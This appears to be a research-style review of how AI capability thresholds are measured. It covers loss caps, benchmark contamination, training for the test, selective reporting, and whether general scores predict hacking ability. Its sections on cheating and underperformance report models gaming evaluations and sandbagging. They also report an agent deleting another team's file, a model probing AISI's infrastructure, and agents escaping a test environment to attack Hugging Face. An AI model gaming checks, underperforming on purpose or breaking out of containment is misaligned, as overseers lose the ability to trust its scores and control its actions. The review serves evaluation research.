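Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies could not lower pretraining loss any further, they would put more effort into RL. Faisal says the likely result would be smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training, which could be less safe. RL teaches a model to do whatever earns a reward, including things its developers did not intend to reward, so a cap might shift progress to a method that is harder to control.

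Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap would leave untouched. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, for which he could obtain both an ECI score and the base model. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured loss on text written after the models' training data ended, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the equation

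ECI = a + b · loss + c · release date.

The coefficient c estimates how much newer models gain per year when their base models predict text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Over two years under such a cap, models could still gain about 14 points. Ivanov doesn't consider this a decisive argument against the proposal, since halving the pace would still slow progress and might even be the right amount of slowdown.

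The equation explains 90% of the variation in ECI, and the result changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material. That weakens Ord's objection to measuring loss on code, at least for open-weight models. But the data come from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a cap, companies could move researchers and computing power from pretraining to RL, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. Progress might also slow down if RL soon reached the limits of what an unchanged base model can learn. It is impossible to tell from Ivanov's 19 models which would happen.

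Lorica notes that companies could also spend the waiting time researching better ways to pretrain, without training a model that crosses the limit. When they reached the monitoring milestone and lifted the cap, the accumulated discoveries might produce a sudden jump, somewhat like the one gw describes at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman adds that someone could steal the discoveries and use them without observing any cap. He would rather limit computing power or require a delay before companies use new models.

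### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan supports sharing loss data, but wants any system of limits to be based on three other measures: a capability score taken after post-training (such as ECI), a direct test of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He includes the third because his main concern is that AI systems will begin to improve themselves without human oversight.

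The evasion test addresses Pachocki's worry more directly than loss does. Companies that want to stop before their monitors fail can try to check whether the monitors still work, instead of inferring it from how well a base model predicts code. The estimate of research speed covers a danger that depends partly on how a company uses a model, so no score of the model alone could capture it.

Some of this measurement has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, and how the company divides its computing power. Because outsiders can't check such figures without access to internal systems, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable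 to that of its own risk assessment teams. Kaplan proposes a similar way to verify measurements of models that outsiders can't use.

Faisal connects Kaplan's framework to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after training. If a new internal model advances the frontier, the company would not use it for AI research for a set number of days. In late November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improvement.

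Kaplan's measures are available later than loss. A company can't calculate an index score that includes the effects of RL, or test a model's skill at evading monitors, until much of the training is complete. By then it has built the model and may be using it internally. Loss can be forecast earlier, so it is more useful as a screen during pretraining. If loss is unexpectedly low, the company could tighten its security and prepare fuller tests before RL begins. It would still need to run those tests if loss were above the limit, as o3 illustrates.

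## How scores are inflated and deflated

A developer can deliberately raise a model's pretraining loss while barely harming the model, and every other averaged capability measure can also misstate ability. Scores are too high when test questions have leaked into the training data, when the developer trained the model for a known type of task or published only its best results, or when the model cheats. They are too low when testers fail to elicit the model's full ability, or when the developer or the model has a reason to keep the score low. Inflated scores are the main problem for a leaderboard, but deflated scores matter more for a deployment threshold.

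### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. It often happens by accident, because developers train on huge collections of public text and code, and a benchmark made from public material can end up in those collections with its answers.

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source projects, and the original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than one problem's ID, produced the fix down to the line numbers.

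GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination may not explain the whole rise, since earlier models may have memorized some of the same fixes, but OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

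Contamination can also distort a fitted scale. *BenchMarker* (2026) applied item response theory to multiple-choice benchmarks and found that contaminated questions had lower difficulty and separated strong models from weak ones less well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits whole benchmarks instead of single questions, but a similar effect seems likely. If most models have memorised part of a benchmark, its fitted difficulty will be too low, and a new model that has not seen the questions will look weaker than it is.

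### Comparing public questions with fresh ones

The standard way to detect contamination is to compare a model's score on public questions with its score on fresh ones of equal difficulty. The difference is a version of the generalisation gap.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, has 615 public questions and 205 private ones. It places them all on one difficulty scale, then estimates each model's ability separately from the two sets. Across 47 model configurations, the median difference between the two estimates was about 0.13 logits, the scale's unit of ability, and 95% of the differences were below about 0.45. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, a gain of 0.13 logits raises that chance to 53%, and a gain of 0.45 raises it to 61%. No model did systematically better on the public questions.

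This is reassuring, but the method can miss contamination that all the models share, because the difficulty values come from the same models' answers. If all 47 had memorised the public questions to a similar degree, those questions would look easier on the scale, and the gap would stay near zero.

*Excess Separability* (2026) ranks benchmark questions by signs of memorisation in a model's internal activity. Suppose the model gets 90% of the top quarter right and 70% of the bottom quarter. Memorisation could explain the 20-point difference, but the top quarter may also be easier, because easy questions are more likely to turn up repeatedly online. The method therefore measures difficulty on a panel of reference models that are older than the benchmark or have verified clean training data. It resamples the two quarters until they are equally hard for the panel, then compares the model's accuracy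 again.

It is hard to make a new hacking test as difficult as an old one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new flaws may be harder to exploit than the old ones, so memory may not explain the whole 61-point difference. The 39% is arguably more alarming, because the model could not have relied on published accounts of those flaws. The 100% also matters, because many computers still run software with old flaws.

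Private questions also may not stay private, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question a tester sends. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such companies can collect every prompt their models receive from Chatbot Arena users. A private set is therefore most trustworthy the first time someone uses it. Certified fresh items, like those in C-test ONE, avoid the problem as long as the examiner makes new ones for each test.

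### Is training for the test cheating?

Fresh random tasks prevent a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on the task generator. If the generator is public, the developer can make a million tasks, train a model on them, and expect it to do well on seeds it has never seen. The gap between its scores on public and fresh tasks will be close to zero, because both scores have risen. Hernández-Orallo lists this kind of "benchmaxing" alongside contamination among the reasons that benchmarks become less useful over time.

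Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such training by fine-tuning models on the same amount of data and varying only how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a test set that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, the share of comparisons a model won rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The training brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

There is a good argument that such gains are real. A model that can solve any new task from a generator has acquired a skill, and we don't usually call it cheating when students practise the kind of problem that will be on the exam. The agents that Zhuo and colleagues trained on hacking challenges improved on three hacking benchmarks. A test of hacking ability should give a higher score to a model that has practised hacking, because the model has become more dangerous.

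The counterargument is that a general score has to indicate abilities the test doesn't measure. Practice on coloured grids can raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-2 without improving its knowledge of chemistry or computer networks. The 76-million-parameter model that came close to the best commercial score of a year earlier is an extreme case.

The same training can make a hacking score more accurate and a general score less accurate. A tester can check how far the gain extends by testing the model on related tasks from another source. For example, if a developer trained a model on networks from one set of generators, improvement on hand-built networks would suggest that the model had learned more than patterns specific to those generators.

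Inflation of this kind produces false alarms in a safety test, but it can also lead to misses, because people choose thresholds by looking at existing models. Suppose that every developer trains for the tests, and that models become able to help with serious cyberattacks at a score of about 80. If a regulator sets the threshold there, a new developer that hasn't trained for the tests could have an equally dangerous model that scores 70.

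### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also get a higher score without changing any model, by testing several versions and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in one month before it released Llama 4. The Arena let a few companies do this without making all their results public.

Every measured score includes some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average.

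In practice the variants differ, and picking the best one is a normal part of developing a product. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and users benefit if the company releases the better version. But the Arena did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

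Capability indices have the same weakness when they use results that developers choose to publish, especially if they keep only the highest score for each benchmark, as Ho and colleagues did.

With a deployment threshold, a company could instead submit the variant or test setup with the lowest score. The lowest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score 21 points too low. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those for private variants. A regulator could require the same, but it would also have to find out about tests a company ran on its own computers.

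### Models that cheat

An automatic scorer checks for a sign of success, such as the secret hidden on a target machine. Sometimes a model can produce that sign without doing the task, for example by finding the answer online or reading it from the testing software. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the other figures in this table:

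| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide enough that the order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

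Gray Swan's cheating rate includes misconduct that might not raise a score on another test. In one example, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A cheating rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's benchmark score is false.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench.

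Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more often. The models also searched the internet less and probed the testing software more.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on some hacking tasks, with no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempts. AISI thinks that the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on that rate. Two equally capable models could therefore get very different scores if nobody audits the results.

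AISI reviews the records of test runs by hand, because models did not reliably report cheating and often left it out of their written reasoning. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes less work because it plants loopholes in the tasks and automatically records when a model uses them. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model might still find one the designer didn't know about.

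Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
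|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The model would have crossed a 40-hour threshold under two of the three treatments, but not under METR's standard one, which counts cheating as failure. That treatment is sensible for a leaderboard, but it can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly had there been no loophole.

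In a hacking test, cheating may itself be evidence of danger. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Faisal describes a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If such a run is scored only as a failure, the score leaves out the test's most important finding.

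### Scores that are too low

Some tests reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an excellent programmer with no memory of the original fixes might have scored about 84%.

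OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of those tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks can inflate scores because their tests accept incomplete fixes, while others can deflate scores because their tests reject good work.

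Weak elicitation lowers scores too. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games by changing two settings, and Claude Fable 5.1's refusals distorted its result on C-test ONE. To help with such problems, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably has fewer safeguards. A tester without access to such a version may measure the effect of the safeguards rather than the model's capability.

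A developer whose model is close to a threshold has little reason to look for the setup that produces the highest score. It could allow fewer attempts or less time for reasoning, and defend either choice as a way to save money. Outside testers would have to try other setups to find out how much the choice affected the score.

Models may also underperform on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that language models could do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge when told to, while keeping their normal scores on general tests. A model that did this without being told to would first have to recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records from both tests and ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

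Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, though recognising a test doesn't prove that a model held back. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, and would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

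A general score can help expose selective underperformance. If a model hides only its hacking ability, its general score stays high, and its hacking score will look unusually low beside those of similar models. That mismatch would justify more testing, even though some models really are weak at hacking. If the model lowers all its scores together, there is no mismatch, and testers would have to compare its scores with its work for ordinary users.

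### What averaging does to the errors

Suppose that an error of δⱼ points affects benchmark j, which has a weight of wⱼ. The error in the average is

Δ = Σ wⱼ · δⱼ.

If contamination inflates the score on one of twenty equally weighted benchmarks by 20 points, the average rises by one point. If a developer trains for all twenty and gains 20 points on each, the average rises by 20 points.

Averaging also reduces the effect of luck. If the random errors on 20 benchmarks are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. Publishing the best of 27 identical variants would then add about 4 points to the score on a single benchmark but only about 0.9 to the average.

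Averaging protects much less against errors that affect many tests at once than against errors in a single test. Refusals and a small token budget can lower scores across the whole set, and a model that cheats on one agent task will probably cheat on others. If half the benchmarks use agents and cheating adds 15 points to each of those, the average is 7.5 points too high.

The protection also depends on how many benchmark results a model has, and ECI requires at least four. In a plain average of four benchmarks, an extra 20 points on one would raise the average by five points. ECI is a fitted scale, so the exact effect would differ, but a model with few results is still easier to misjudge.

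A developer could lower a model's average by three points by taking 60 points off one of the twenty benchmarks, but that would look suspicious. Taking three points off each benchmark would lower the average by the same amount and be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of settings. That drop might be enough to get the model under the threshold.

### Where each measure is vulnerable

| Measure | Contamination | Training to the test | Selective reporting | Cheating by the model | Scores that are too low |
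|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal tests | Low if items are fresh | Possible, by practising similar sequences or environments | Low if an outsider gives the test | Low for sequences without tools; higher for interactive tasks | High, as refusals on C-test ONE showed |
| Factor scores | One leak has little effect; shared leaks can distort the factor | High if developers train for the whole set | Moderate, because missing results affect which models and tests the analysis can use | High if many of the tests use agents | High if one poor setup affects every test |
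| Capability indices | One leak has little effect if a model has many results | High if developers train for most of the benchmarks | High if developers supply the results | High for unaudited agent benchmarks | High, especially for models with few results |
| Generated suites | Low with new seeds | High if the generator is public | Moderate, because developers can choose the setup | High if agents can reach the scoring software | High if the setup is weak or a faulty task has no solution |
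| Pretraining loss | Low on newly written text | Moderate, by training on similar text | High while each company chooses its own test text | Very low, because the base model only predicts text | High, because developers can raise loss on purpose and it misses later training |

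## How well a general score predicts a dangerous ability

Even if no test questions had leaked, the model hadn't cheated, and testers had drawn out everything it could do, its general score would still measure general ability. The decision to release a model depends on particular abilities, such as hacking. How useful the score is therefore depends on how uncertain we remain about the dangerous ability once we know the score.

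### A worked example

Put general ability G and a dangerous ability D on standard scales, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across some group of models. Assume that the two are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. Set the danger level at D = 1.5, which 6.7% of the models exceed. If the correlation between G and D is r, models with a general score of g have dangerous abilities centred on r · g, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that such a model is past the danger level is

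P(D > 1.5 | G = g) = 1 − Φ((1.5 − r · g) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

With a correlation of 0.9, a model with a general score of 1.0 has an expected dangerous ability of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.436. The danger level of 1.5 is 0.6 higher, or 1.38 standard deviations, so the model has about an 8% chance of exceeding it. To keep that chance below 1%, the expected value must be at least 2.33 standard deviations below the danger level. The expected value can then be at most 1.5 − 2.33 × 0.436 = 0.484, which corresponds to a general score of at most 0.484 / 0.9 = 0.54.

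| Correlation | Chance of danger at a score of 1.0 | Highest score with a chance below 1% | Share of models above that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4% | 0.81 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.54 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 13% | −0.23 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 12% | −1.03 | 85% |

A 1% limit makes sense if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit would send 29% of models for full testing, and more than three quarters of those would be harmless. That many false alarms is tolerable for a screen but not for a deployment threshold. With a correlation of 0.7, the cut-off falls below the average model's score, and a developer could skip fewer than half of its full tests.

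### Which correlation to believe

Some published correlations are close to 0.9. For example, capability scores fit METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Others are lower, such as the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. If a dangerous ability's correlation with a general score is also about 0.68, the 0.7 row is the better guide.

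In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such relationships directly. They suspected that many "safety" benchmarks measured general capability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They took 27 base models and 26 chat models, rescaled their results on 12 capability benchmarks, and used the first principal component as each model's general score. For the chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then reversed the scales of some safety benchmarks so that a higher result always meant a safer model, and computed the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the general scores.

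Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy users, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with the general capability score. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.80 with training compute, so compute alone predicted MT-Bench scores about as well as a dozen capability benchmarks combined.

Ren and colleagues regard a high correlation with general capability as a defect in a safety benchmark, because the benchmark then adds little to what general tests measure. But a strong correlation with dangerous knowledge would help someone who wants to use a general score as a screen. If the benchmark is scored so that higher means safer, this correlation is strongly negative, because more capable models score as less safe. Ren and colleagues also warn that it is hard to guess in advance which benchmarks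 will be independent of general capability, so a developer would have to measure the correlation for each danger separately.

Correlations like these usually come from a mixture of weak and strong models, and they overstate how well a general score separates the strong ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The models that Ren and colleagues list range from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, with a general score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, with 4.85. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58. Almost any hard test will separate the Qwen model from the other two, but that doesn't show which of those two is better at hacking.

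If r is the correlation across all models, and the general scores of frontier models are spread only k times as widely, the correlation among frontier models is

r′ = r · k / √(1 − r² + r² · k²).

Suppose general scores have a correlation of 0.9 with a dangerous ability across all models, and the standard deviation of general scores among frontier models is one third of that among all models. The correlation among frontier models is then only 0.57. Knowing a frontier model's general score would reduce the typical error in predicting its dangerous ability by only 18%, compared with guessing the frontier average.

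The 8% chance in the example holds only if frontier models lie as close to the line as other models do, and they probably lie farther from it. Weak models all fail a hard hacking test, so their results are easy to predict and make the overall fit look tight. If the standard deviation around the line were 0.7 for frontier models instead of 0.436, a model scoring 1.0 would have a 20% chance of being past the danger level.

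Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as examples of benchmarks that correlate highly with others over several years even though current models differ on them. Random error has the opposite effect, because a dangerous-capability evaluation with few tasks gives noisy results that make a real relationship look weaker. Addressing both problems requires many attempts by many models released at about the same time.

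### Knowing about hacking and doing it

Researchers often measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test with questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Meta used the test's cybersecurity questions to decide whether it could release the weights of a programming model called Code World Model (CWM). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM with three other open models on these questions and on practical hacking tests.

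| Model | WMDP cybersecurity questions | Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | Steps completed on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% |

The model with the best score on the knowledge questions solved the fewest Cybench challenges (7), and the model with the worst score solved the most (11). That difference could easily be luck, but there is no sign that a lead of nine percentage points on the questions helped.

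Knowledge seems to have mattered more on the practice machines, where the two models with the best WMDP scores also completed the most steps. On these machines, the testers described the weaknesses in advance, and whenever a model failed a step, they gave it the correct result and let it continue. Knowing the right technique is most useful with this kind of help. None of the four models fully took over any of the ten machines.

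These results are only a lower bound on what the models can do. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every task, with only two basic tools. Meta also didn't try retraining the models to remove their tendency to withhold help. Some of gpt-oss-120b's answers described an attack in general terms without carrying it out, which may have lowered its Cybench score.

CWM also suggests that a model's strength in one skill may be a poor guide to its ability in a related one. It has 32 billion parameters and competes with larger models on software engineering benchmarks, but it did no better overall at hacking than the other open models. A general score that included a lot of programming tasks would have overestimated the danger.

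### Equal general scores, unequal hacking

A much larger mismatch appeared in December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest of a series of simulated company networks it had built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Earlier networks had a planted route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has none, and its security design went through a review like that of a real business network.

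In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both newer models succeed in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Even allowing for luck, 11 successes in 11 runs suggest a true success rate above 70%.

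GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out a few months apart, so comparing them is a good test of whether general scores would have shown the change.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 7.8% | 62.7% |
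| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | None | 11 of 11 |

The two models tie on the Intelligence Index because the newer model's gains and losses cancelled out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, and about 80 Elo points on long office projects. It lost about 80 Elo points on another set of professional tasks, and 2 to 3 points each on tests that included customer support and scientific programming. A developer comparing the two models only on this index would have cleared GPT-6 Astra.

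ECI did better. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which equals about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. No one would infer from a 4-point gain that a model had gone from complete failure to complete success against a hardened network. But the gain would have triggered full testing under a rule that covered any model likely to be more capable than its predecessors. The large gain on ARC-AGI-3 would also have justified full testing. The same model therefore looks unchanged, slightly better or much better depending on which general measure a developer uses.

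The FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench figures come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In FrontierCyber, models try to break into real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on the medium and hard tasks and more than quadrupled it on the easy ones, though neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Hacking ability rose a lot, but by less than one would infer from Zero Energy alone.

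METR's time horizons can't show how much the models differ in their ability to work alone on long tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends heavily on how its cheating is treated. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that, based on specific tests of the model, it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. That level is for models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

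AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A real company with alert defenders might well have stopped the attack. These caveats matter less for comparing the models, if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same conditions. But three models from one company are too few to estimate a correlation, and AISI hasn't yet published results for other developers' models on this range.

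### When every step has to work

An attack on a network can fail at any point, which helps explain how a modest general improvement can produce such a sudden change. If an attack has n steps, and a model completes each with probability p regardless of the others, its chance of completing them all is

P(success) = pⁿ.

For an attack with 32 steps:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
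|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a task rises from 95% to 99%, a benchmark of separate short tasks would record a gain of four points. The model's chance of completing a long network attack could almost quadruple, because every step has to succeed.

Models can also become more reliable by noticing and correcting their mistakes. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, then learns to recognise failures and retry each failed step once, with the same odds. It would complete 99% of the steps, and its chance of finishing the attack would rise from 3% to 72%. A test that allows only one answer per question would not show this improvement.

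AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simple formula fits these results fairly well. If a run ends at the first failed step, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. The formula then predicts that out of 10 runs, Opus 4.6 would finish about 2 and Mythos Preview between 4 and 5. Both did somewhat worse, probably because the steps aren't equally hard and many runs got stuck in the same places. Still, a difference of about two percentage points in the success rate per step is enough to separate a model that never finishes from one that sometimes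 does.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the same effect in terms of the general score: where a benchmark's curve is steep, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". In principle, a developer could find the score at which models start to succeed at hacking a hardened network and set a cut-off just below it. But a single ECI score can have a margin of error of several points, which is as large as the whole gap between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which always did.

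Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning than a general score or a pass-or-fail result. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones, which was reason to expect that a later model would finish it. Testers can therefore anticipate some apparently sudden jumps, but only if they run the specific test before any model passes it.

### Specialists and filtered training data

A general score can also fail to predict a dangerous ability when a developer has made a model unusually strong or weak in one subject. Some specialised models can't get an ECI score. A model trained on DNA sequences, for example, writes DNA instead of English, so it can't answer exam questions or repair software and has no results to average.

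In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used two DNA models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. This shows that a model can have a powerful and potentially dangerous skill while being useless at everything a general score measures. It doesn't show that the models could help a novice make a weapon, because these viruses don't infect people and the work required expert biologists.

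Filtering the training data can produce a model with ordinary general ability and little dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models had far less knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Two models with nearly the same general score could therefore get very different results on WMDP's biology questions, and a cut-off based on the general score would treat them alike.

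But filtering makes a model safer only in some circumstances. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. A filtered model that has strong general abilities and internet access might therefore make up for some of the knowledge it lacks. In that case, its general score would be a better guide to the danger than its score on a closed-book knowledge test.

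An outsider can't assume that a developer has filtered its data in this way. Reflection, an AI company, released an open-weight model called Beam with more than 500 billion parameters. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection removed unnecessary personal data and sexual content before training, but put off filters for individual harms until future models. It relied on later training to make Beam refuse dangerous requests. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the underlying knowledge, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away.

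One way to spot a specialized model is to compare its general score with its score in the dangerous subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales subject scores to the same level as the general index, so a Cyber ECI well above a model's general ECI would suggest that the model is unusually good at hacking for its general level. This works only if the subject score includes suitable tests. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and few test whether it can find a new one, so a model that was exceptional only at finding flaws might not stand out.

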